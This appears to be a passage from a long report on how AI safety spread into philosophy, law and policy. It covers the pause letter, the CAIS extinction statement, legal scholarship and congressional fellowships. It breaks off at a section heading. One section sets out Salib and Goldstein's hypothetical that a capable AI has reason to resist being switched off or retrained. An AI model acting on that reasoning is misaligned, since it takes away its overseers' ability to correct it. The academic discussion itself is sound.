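FLI did better in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), also published on 31 March. It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers deeply concerning, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. It argued that working on present harms did not rule out working on future ones. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best humans, but argued that systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them. For example, researchers had shown that a model meant to design drugs could design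 biochemical weapons instead. FLI could easily have included a paragraph like this in the letter itself, and by the time the FAQs appeared, the critics were already talking to reporters.

For Häggström, the main question is whether the risk of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on the risk is wasted even if AI ethics loses nothing, but if she is wrong, asking safety researchers to be quiet is dangerous. Häggström argues that machines could surpass people at whatever it takes to gain power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that their aims may differ from ours unless somebody solves the alignment problem. He complains that ethicists seldom say which of these steps fails. DAIR's reply, for example, calls the danger hypothetical without saying why. But FLI's letter didn't set out the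 argument either, and left readers to find it in the footnote.

Whether safety takes attention away from ethics depends partly on whether total coverage of AI grows. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, five on each subject. If it raises safety to eight and still prints ten, ethics falls to two. If the added excitement leads it to print twenty, ethics gains an article even with only 30 per cent of the total. Häggström cites a 2023 review by Grunewald that found a substantial rise in attention and resources for AI ethics in the months after the letter, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused much of that rise. An experiment by Friedrich found that people who first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's results on alarming headlines.

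This evidence weakens the charge of distraction but does not address the complaint about flattery. A warning could increase public concern about every kind of harm and still make companies' products sound more capable than they are.

Häggström also recommends that the safety side change its own arguments. He has used longtermist reasoning and still thinks it is valid, but he has become less keen on using it in public. If AI could kill people alive today, there is no need to mention generations thousands of years away, and mentioning them may suggest that the problem can wait.

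### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it by that day, according to Goudarzi (2023).

The sentence contains no deadline, policy, footnotes or description of existing systems, so there was much less to dispute. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* who had also signed FLI's letter thought a simple statement made it easier to assemble a broad coalition and keep discussion on the subject. The signatories included David Chalmers, a philosopher; Marian Croak, the head of responsible AI at Google; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote a study of how to bridge the two fields. DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*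 that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not.

Complaints that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms surged after the two letters, and in the summer of 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the second letter. Their signatures gave it authority, but also made it easier to believe the charge that such warnings flatter the companies' own technology, because executives who say that their technology could end the world are also saying how powerful it is. Häggström observes that after signing, they continued to race each other to develop it.

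### Whether the letter was a mistake

The letter was more unilateral than its 31,810 signatures suggest. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, other AI experts and the heads of several organisations. FLI says the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Their signatures therefore show that many people agreed with the text, but not how many others would have advised against publishing it. In terms of Bostrom's model, FLI pooled its judgement with a few advisers and then acted for a whole field. FLI would probably have discovered the worst problem if it had emailed the researchers who wrote the twelve works cited in the letter.

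Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the letter deeply flawed and refused to sign it, but at the time he was glad that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he calls that reaction a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the CAIS statement and that opponents have used it for years as a "club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, by claiming that all such people wanted a pause, when most did not. If he is right, the letter harmed people who had never supported it, and they have had as much trouble distancing themselves from the word "pause" as 80,000 Hours had with "earning to give". But he doesn't measure this effect, and people who enjoy mocking such warnings might have found another reason to do so.

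FLI also made avoidable errors. Early lists of signatories included LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but both signatures were fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and FLI began checking names. Musk's signature was genuine, but it also caused trouble. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so some people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. His foundation had also given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Dori-Hacohen called it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about untruth when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it.

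The letter cannot have created the hostility between the fields, because Aaronson had described that hostility four months earlier. But it did add a grievance by citing four researchers' work in support of a campaign they opposed. A milder form of duplication made this worse. By their account, they had proposed some of the same remedies in 2021, but FLI cited their paper only for its opening warning. We would need surveys of AI ethicists from before and after the letter to know how much their opinion of the safety field fell.

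The benefits are as hard to measure. No leading lab paused. FLI assessed its own campaign only three days after launching it. It reported intense press coverage and said that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments for faster progress on its ethical principles for AI. It also said that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked American regulators that week to stop new releases of GPT, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced the request.

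### Attempts at common ground

In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address current and future harms. But some critics of the pause letter moved further from the safety field. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ideas behind advanced AI to a group of movements that included transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and linked these movements to eugenics. Torres argues that safety researchers and the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible share a tradition, so even those now calling for a slowdown will rejoin the race once they think they have solved alignment.

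Häggström concedes that the behaviour of the leading labs gives this some support. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of unfairly quoting Hinton's statement that being replaced by machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton added that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström is less generous when he speculates that the ethicists' politics stop them from understanding a danger that would kill everybody equally. This is as unlikely to persuade them as talk of eugenics is to persuade safety researchers. He still wants the two fields to unite against those who play down every risk.

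FLI's next major statement, on 22 October 2025, changed the alliances. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The second condition gave the public a say, which the "Stochastic Parrots" statement had called for in 2023. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark writes that he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign and none did, which made it hard to argue that the statement was helping them sell their products.

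FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. It also names Paolo Benanti, an AI ethicist and theologian who advises the Pope on AI, but none of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, who may not have been asked to sign. Tegmark claims in the release that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Critics could easily have called this an exaggeration, because FLI's poll had found that 5 per cent supported unregulated development, which is a different question, and that 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe.

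The policy writer Dean Ball made a more substantial objection. He argued that enforcing the ban would require a global authority with nearly unchecked power, which could be as bad as the danger the ban was meant to prevent. Tegmark answered that reformers had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to implement.

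The broadest joint effort was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. It combines the ban on superintelligence with demands about monopolies, children, privacy, addictive chatbots and companies' liability. FLI, several groups that campaign against extinction risk, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all endorsed it. So did Whittaker, who had dismissed the risk of extinction as a ghost story. She could endorse it without changing her mind, because the declaration never mentions extinction. It also condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In 2023, the "Stochastic Parrots" team had accused FLI itself of sharing a similar vision.

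Researchers have moved more slowly than campaigners. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways of bringing the fields together: connecting their members, reconciling their moral outlooks, and working on shared problems. They doubt that the first two are always feasible or even desirable, and concentrate on the third. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) still describes the debate as a "recursive loop" of incompatible values and methods, caused only partly by money and competition.

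### Philosophers and the arguments themselves

Philosophers were already arguing about narrower questions in AI safety before the letter. One concerned the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. In 2021 Müller and Cannon objected in the philosophy journal *Ratio* that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that killing people is wrong by our values, which the machine might not share. The dispute involves the old question of whether someone can fully understand that an act is wrong and still not care. A philosopher who has studied that question for years can contribute without first deciding whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

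The pause letter gave philosophers nothing of this kind to work on. Daily Nous shared it with the profession on 29 March in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), so some readers may have first encountered AI safety through a request for their signature.

CAIS tried another approach that year by paying academic philosophers to spend several months as fellows, working on conceptual problems in AI safety. One fellow, Elliott Thornley, disputed a common claim among safety researchers, that certain theorems prove agents must act as if they were maximising a single measure of value, or else risk choosing a plan that is worse than another in every respect. In his essay *There are no coherence theorems*, he argued that no theorem proves this. Another fellow, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, later worked with Jacqueline Harding to defend the broad definition of AI safety that includes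 bias and privacy. These philosophers had chosen to apply, so their work is weak evidence of how the rest of the profession sees the field. But they did correct and widen it, which they could not have done just by signing a public statement.

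## Case report from law: entering an established discipline

For well over a century, courts have been deciding who pays for the harm dangerous products cause and when an employer is liable for an employee's mistakes. Anyone who proposes a legal rule for AI is therefore likely to reinvent one that already has a name, a textbook chapter and known defects. Most of the people who brought AI safety into law schools had some protection against this because they were lawyers before they worked on AI safety.

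### From future generations to AI

The earliest organisation, the Legal Priorities Project, grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018 and introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum two years later. Christoph Winter, who taught law at the Mexican university ITAM, led it. The other founders, Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett, had legal training but were near the start of their careers, and O'Keefe also worked at OpenAI. The founders wanted to establish a field called "legal priorities research" to study what legal scholars should work on. Their first answers, guided by longtermism, were advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

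A reader suggested recruiting law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic. The project replied that it was wary of growing too fast, because it wanted good work to establish the field's reputation first. 80,000 Hours had done the opposite in its early years and regretted it.

In early 2022 the Legal Priorities Project advertised four senior research positions and received 79 applications, 38 of them from assistant, associate or full professors. It hired one person. In its report on that year, the project said its main bottleneck was a lack of senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. Its caution about whom to admit may have created part of this shortage, since a professor of administrative law can probably learn what existential risk means faster than a longtermist can learn administrative law.

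Its 2022 Summer Institute had a similar problem. The aim was to reach people with less exposure to these ideas, and 402 of the 473 applicants had little or none, but they received only 14 of the 35 places. About 3 per cent of them got in, compared with 30 per cent of those who already knew the ideas. The familiar applicants may have been stronger in other ways, but most places in a programme meant to widen the field still went to people who already knew its ideas.

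After FTX collapsed, the project reported that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work. This was the staff's impression, not a survey result, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news about their own subject. They also thought that transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and that ChatGPT had made lawyers take AI more seriously. The project moved towards AI risk and later became the Institute for Law & AI. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* attributes the change to the importance of AI and a gap in legal research, and does not mention FTX. Whatever the balance of reasons, the founders dropped the longtermist label, which had become a burden, before the project was firmly associated with it.

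### Law professors write an agenda

A second group formed inside the law schools. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The following March, eight of the legal scholars published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They also used it to announce the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where scholars can discuss drafts. Three of the eight, who already knew how legal academia works, run CLAIR: Yonathan Arbel (private law), Peter Salib (constitutional law and economics) and Kevin Frazier.

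The agenda groups its questions by field of law, so a tax or antitrust scholar can find a problem that suits her skills. Several are ones a safety researcher might not know to ask. One is whether AI companies would break antitrust law if they agreed to pause development together, as the Future of Life Institute had asked them to do a year earlier. Another is whether the government, if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, would be "taking" property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

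The group also wanted the prestige of a leading law review to make the subject respectable to other professors. Manifund's *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety* describes a plan by Arbel, Salib and Frazier to hold a symposium with such a journal. They thought the main risk was that no top journal would be interested. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, could not pay because it ran out of money for such projects.

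### How law schools responded

Salib gives the fullest first-hand account of this work in Filan's 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. He first wrote about how machine learning could improve the law, for example by helping courts decide which lawsuits could proceed as class actions. At the time, young scholars could not apply for jobs as specialists in law and AI, and had to present themselves as experts in a field such as civil procedure. Salib became worried about extinction after following the progress of language models and reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

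When he raised the subject, other legal academics asked whether it was science fiction and why an AI would hate people. He had the idea for his best-known paper early in his career but mostly left it alone until he had nearly finished building an ordinary-looking case for tenure. He now has tenure, according to his University of Houston Law Center profile. His caution suggests that junior lawyers saw the subject as a risk to their careers, as some cryobiologists did with cryonics, though nobody seems to have punished him for working on it.

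The paper, written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, concerns AI systems whose goals partly conflict with ours. At present, a company owns its system and can switch it off or retrain it, so a capable system has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

Contract law solves a smaller version of this problem. A buyer might gain more by taking goods without paying than by making an honest deal, but the threat of a lawsuit reverses that, so he pays and nobody has to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims. Courts could then enforce a trade of computing time for medical research, though not a promise not to destroy humanity, because no judges would be left to enforce it. The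 prospect of many more trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Salib accepts that this does not work for a system strong enough to win a conflict with little loss to itself.

He expected lawyers to reject the premise, because when he presented an earlier paper he had spent most of his time persuading law faculties that future AI systems might have goals at all. At Fordham Law School in autumn 2024, however, the audience accepted the premise for discussion and engaged with the argument immediately. Legal academics asked how anyone would know which AI had signed a contract, since property and contracts depend on stable identities. People worried about existential risk were more interested in computing power and the supply of AI labour. The identity question is a good example of what an adjacent field can contribute, because the proposal fails if a system can escape its debts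 by copying itself.

Salib cannot fully explain the warmer reception but credits the release of more capable AI agents. Fordham may also have been unusually well prepared, since Chinmayi Sharma, one of the agenda's eight authors, teaches there. Salib was also received warmly elsewhere, including by business lawyers at Oxford. This change within a few years is evidence that early scepticism did not make the profession as a whole lastingly resistant. But he was speaking to different audiences, and the professors who had dismissed the idea may have stayed away.

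### Student editors

The University of Virginia's law review accepted the paper, which surprised Salib. Students choose the articles and check the footnotes at the leading American law reviews, whereas experts decide what journals publish in most disciplines. Salib believes that all of the roughly 60 editors at the *Harvard Law Review* vote on each article. He weakly favours the system because students are clever and numerous, and because a few established reviewers cannot block an idea for being unfashionable. He concedes that students know the literature less well than experts and are worse at judging whether an argument is new.

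This makes law easier for AI safety to enter than many other disciplines, but it offers less protection against duplication. An editor who checks 300 footnotes will find out whether each source supports its claim, but may not notice that the most important source is missing.

Publication is also weaker evidence of acceptance than it appears. Salib says that, to a first approximation, "no one reads law review articles", not even law professors. The ideas in these articles can still matter when an official wants a ready-made policy. Lina Khan criticised the prevailing approach to monopolies in a student article for the *Yale Law Journal*, and President Biden later chose her to lead the Federal Trade Commission. Salib hopes that governments will use work on AI in the same way once they decide they must act.

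### Liability for harm nobody could pay for

Many people who worry about AI think developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who used to work on climate policy, has a proposal that starts from the cases where that rule fails. He spoke about it at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in February 2026.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a system that might fail. In 99 failures out of 100 the damage is $10 million, and in the other it is $1 trillion. On average, a failure costs society about $10 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it owns, so a failure costs it only about $1 billion on average. It will therefore spend too little on prevention. Ordinary insurance does not solve this problem, because no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

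Weil proposes collecting the missing money after smaller accidents. If an accident shows that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages, even if nobody had been malicious or reckless. In this example, the company would pay about $9.1 billion extra after each $10 million accident. It could afford that, and its expected costs would then equal the expected harm.

An award of $9.1 billion would be difficult to uphold because it is about 909 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. A defender of the proposal could reply that the court was limiting punishment, whereas these payments would correct an incentive. A judge would have to accept that distinction and trust an estimate of how likely a catastrophe had been, even though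 none happened.

Since at least the 1980s, economists of law have studied the problem of defendants who cannot pay. Weil extended this work to AI and found a remedy that courts already use for other purposes. A safety researcher working alone might well have stopped at "developers should pay" and probably would not have known about the limit on punitive damages.

### Older and parallel work

Legal training does not guarantee that a group will build on existing work. Arbel and colleagues ask what the literature on incomplete contracts can teach about misspecified goals, a question Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield began to answer in 2018. The question is large enough for more than one paper, so the newer work does not necessarily duplicate the older. Nobody seems to have checked how often new papers in this area repeat settled doctrine.

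Other legal scholars were organising at the same time. Matthew Sag and Charlotte Tschider founded the *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* in early 2022, more than a year before the San Francisco meeting. GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* describes a July 2023 event where lawyers and machine learning experts met, mainly to discuss intellectual property and privacy. These groups worked on different subjects from CLAIR, but they needed some of the same knowledge, such as how developers train a model and who controls it afterwards.

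Salib also describes a "whole mountain" of law review articles on whether AI will discriminate by race or gender, and says the scholars who write them are basically uninterested in existential risk. He suspects that years of broken promises from social media companies have taught them to distrust what the industry says about its technology. This is one side's explanation of the other, and those scholars might instead say they find the arguments weak or the evidence thin. Salib regrets the division because the two groups' legal and technical concerns overlap.

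The main academic study of the early movement was also written from an insider's perspective. For *Existential advocacy*, Bliss (2022) spent a year studying lawyers who work to reduce existential risk, and identified a tension between speaking for future generations and including a wide range of people alive today. Bliss held a one-year research position at the Legal Priorities Project in 2022, and the project listed the article among its papers. These ties gave him excellent access but make the study a poor substitute for an outside assessment.

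### Growth and its causes

The successor organisation is now much larger. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its expenses as $5.1 million, compared with about $1.1 million in 2022, and its staff as 28, up from 20 at the start of 2025. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year, though about 1,100 of these were for a new winter programme. Former LawAI researchers work at the European AI Office, and Winter is now an assistant professor at Cambridge.

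Outreach may not explain all of this. Interest in AI law was rising anyway, as the roundtable and the GenLaw workshop show, and many of the 6,089 applicants may have wanted any good job in a fashionable subject. LawAI also reports that fellows in its European programme gave it 9.6 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but that score excludes the thousands of applicants it turned down. LawAI could measure its effect by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants it narrowly accepted.

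Such programmes can lead to research. Janna Tay, for example, started a working group on law and AI after taking part in the Legal Priorities Project's activities. She later helped O'Keefe, Winter and Ketan Ramakrishnan write the article that introduced LawAI's most ambitious idea, law-following AI.

### Teaching machines to obey the law

Liability makes people answer for what their AI systems do, while law-following AI would build the restraint into the systems themselves. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* uses the term for agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. An agent told to raise a company's profits, for example, would not fix prices with a competitor. The workshop brought more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related disciplines to Cambridge, and LawAI planned a second for June 2026.

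Winter argues that laws are a more legitimate guide for machines than values a company has chosen, because voters can change laws. Laws are also written down, and courts have spent a long time settling what they mean. But a machine that only obeys the law can still do a lot of harm, since much cruel or reckless behaviour is legal somewhere. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, so lawyers would have to decide what counts as intent in a machine. These are problems for legal scholars at least as much as for engineers.

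LawAI has extended the idea to treaties in a paper on agents that would follow international agreements. It also plans more work on "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep a government's choices open while the course of AI remains uncertain.

### Practising lawyers

Most lawyers do not write for law reviews, and some recent outreach addresses them directly. In 2026 a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights appealed to colleagues to join AI safety, arguing that the field now lacks political will more than research, and that lawyers know legislators, judges and journalists. The barrister has also noticed that colleagues stop following AI news because companies keep pressing new tools on them. An invitation to discuss AI safety may therefore look like another sales pitch.

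Lawyers who join on these terms will mostly be advocates, and will risk their credibility by taking sides. The claim that research is no longer the bottleneck is also doubtful in law, where even Weil's prominent proposal still depends on an unsettled constitutional question.

Organisers are still learning how to explain what they want from lawyers. In Harvard Law School's September 2025 lunch talk, *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk*, Arbel and Salib assumed no technical background and set aside time for questions about careers. The organiser of the *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, an event that paired legal work with alignment research, asked LessWrong readers where she might be failing to communicate its purpose, though lawyers who had ignored the invitation could probably have told her more.

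## Case reports from policy: fellowships, a California bill and public campaigns

Attempts to influence policy leave a fuller public record than workshops do, though opponents and journalists write much of it. A law professor who dislikes a workshop can ignore the next invitation, but political opponents can also find out who paid for a policy effort, tell reporters and raise money against its organisers.

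### Paying for staff in Congress

Few people who work for Congress understand AI well. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, quotes a former aide, Travis Moore, who blames tight staff budgets and the closure in 1995 of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on such subjects. The shortage has lasted. When Representative Nathaniel Moran advertised for an AI fellow in October 2026, he appeared to be the only House member recruiting personal staff to work on nothing but AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*

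In 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered to pay for some of the missing staff through a fellowship for people who were interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology and wanted to try a career in policy. Most would have no policy experience. Those going to federal agencies and think tanks trained part-time for eight weeks, then had to find an office that would take them within two months or leave the programme. Those going to Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, then spent another three interviewing. Once placed, they would brief members, help draft legislation and build coalitions. Open Philanthropy expected little trouble placing the congressional fellows, because about 100 offices had wanted one of the 30 that a scientific association offered in 2019.

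Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the programme and in 2022 turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says he got the idea while hiring for a Georgetown University think tank, which found it risky to take on technical experts who had never worked in policy. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000, far less than AI companies pay. He wanted people who would accept a government salary when the fellowship ended.

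### The charge of hidden influence

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

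Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, much as the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had complained about the pause letter. She also thought that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the conditions. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and its director of AI strategy was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

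A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that the organization had acquired no shares through its 2017 grant, and that rules for the most advanced models would cost the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

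His last point needs some qualification. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it is large, but those who regard talk of extinction as science fiction are unlikely to apply for such a fellowship. A programme can therefore end up with like-minded recruits without rejecting anyone for their beliefs.

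The charge of concealment is weaker. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. But Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme under its own name, and Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's website. Both organisations were less open about money. Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

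Other outlets took up the story. Four days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", a stronger claim than Politico's evidence supported. By 20 October, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) had linked most of a group of new AI think tanks to effective altruism.

### Ordinary practice in policy fellowships

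Outside groups have paid for congressional staff for decades, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do so. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run such a programme for 50 years. Moore founded another, TechCongress, modelled on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Less than two months after the article on Horizon, Bordelon reported that AI companies were also helping to pay for fellows.

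| Programme | Fellows | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS, main programme | More than 270 in 2023 | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits |
| AAAS, AI group | Six in the Senate in 2023 | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia |
| TechCongress | 140 since 2016 | Philanthropies, with no corporate money in recent years |
| Horizon | More than a dozen on AI in October 2023 | Open Philanthropy at first, later other donors too |

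A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI proposed the AAAS group over dinner and asked friends at the companies to contribute. Horizon gave the group $150,000. Stretton also objected to this programme, so his complaint was about a common practice and not only about effective altruists.

Like the other programs, Horizon paid its fellows, trained them and let offices choose them, but unlike the others it relied at first on a single donor with strong views on the subject its fellows worked on. TechCongress tries to avoid that problem. Moore treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a red flag, because he is looking for people with a general interest in technology policy. Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want specific policy outcomes, but that rule is hard to apply to a founding donor whose views are already well known.

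Industry also reaches staff more directly. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. A fellowship probably brings more influence than a trip like this, because it lasts a year or more rather than a few days. But a fellow also answers to a senator's staff, who can ignore the fellow's advice.

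Nobody has shown how much the fellows influenced policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Both offices had good reason to play down outside influence. A fairer test would compare the bills and hearing questions of offices that hosted a fellow with those of similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

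### What happened to the programme

Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By autumn 2025, when that article appeared, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress. Horizon (2026) says over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. It has since been recruiting for 2027 and now offers salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

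Judging by these figures, the article did no visible damage to the programme. But hosts paid nothing for the fellows, so an office that badly needed help might accept one despite disliking the funder, and nobody counts the offices that quietly declined.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, later made the same charge. Critics in 2023 had complained that the fellows would neglect discrimination and privacy, but the Examiner was more concerned with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. It pointed out that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments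 about AI.

The later article repeats word for word what Stretton had told Politico two years earlier. Old coverage helped keep the accusation in circulation, much as it had kept people associating 80,000 Hours with earning to give.

### California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The final version covered AI models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a scale only a few companies were likely to reach soon.

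A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as a biological weapons attack that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

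Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also objected, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian members of Congress. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm universities and small companies that build on openly released models, because developers might stop releasing such models for fear of liability for other people's changes. Wiener made several amendments in response. Anthropic, which had asked for many of them, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

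The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener had limited the bill to the largest models partly to spare start-ups and universities, so a concession to one group of critics gave the governor a reason to veto it. Some of the state's largest companies had also lobbied Newsom for a veto, which may have influenced his decision.

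### The second bill

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for advanced AI. Their June 2025 report favoured more disclosure by developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then expanded a new bill, SB 53, to include similar measures, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
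| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

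There is fairly good evidence that SB 1047 made it easier to pass the second bill. Newsom announced his group of experts when he vetoed SB 1047, so without the bill he would not have had that occasion to appoint them. Li opposed SB 1047 but helped write the advice behind the second bill. Encode sponsored both bills, which suggests that the first one's defeat had not ruined its standing in Sacramento. And a law that only requires companies to publish plans must have looked moderate after a bill that would have exposed them to lawsuits over disasters.

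SB 53 might still have passed without its predecessor. In May 2024, before the veto, the leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most had done so by the time Newsom signed SB 53, so the law largely made a voluntary practice compulsory. In any year, that would have been easier than requiring audits and a duty of care, which the companies had never promised.

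Whether the sponsors gained overall depends on how much those missing duties matter. SB 1047 can be called a useful failure if published plans lead companies to behave more safely. The case for that view is weaker if only liability would change their behaviour, because the state has still not adopted it and its opponents were better organised by 2025.

### The industry organises

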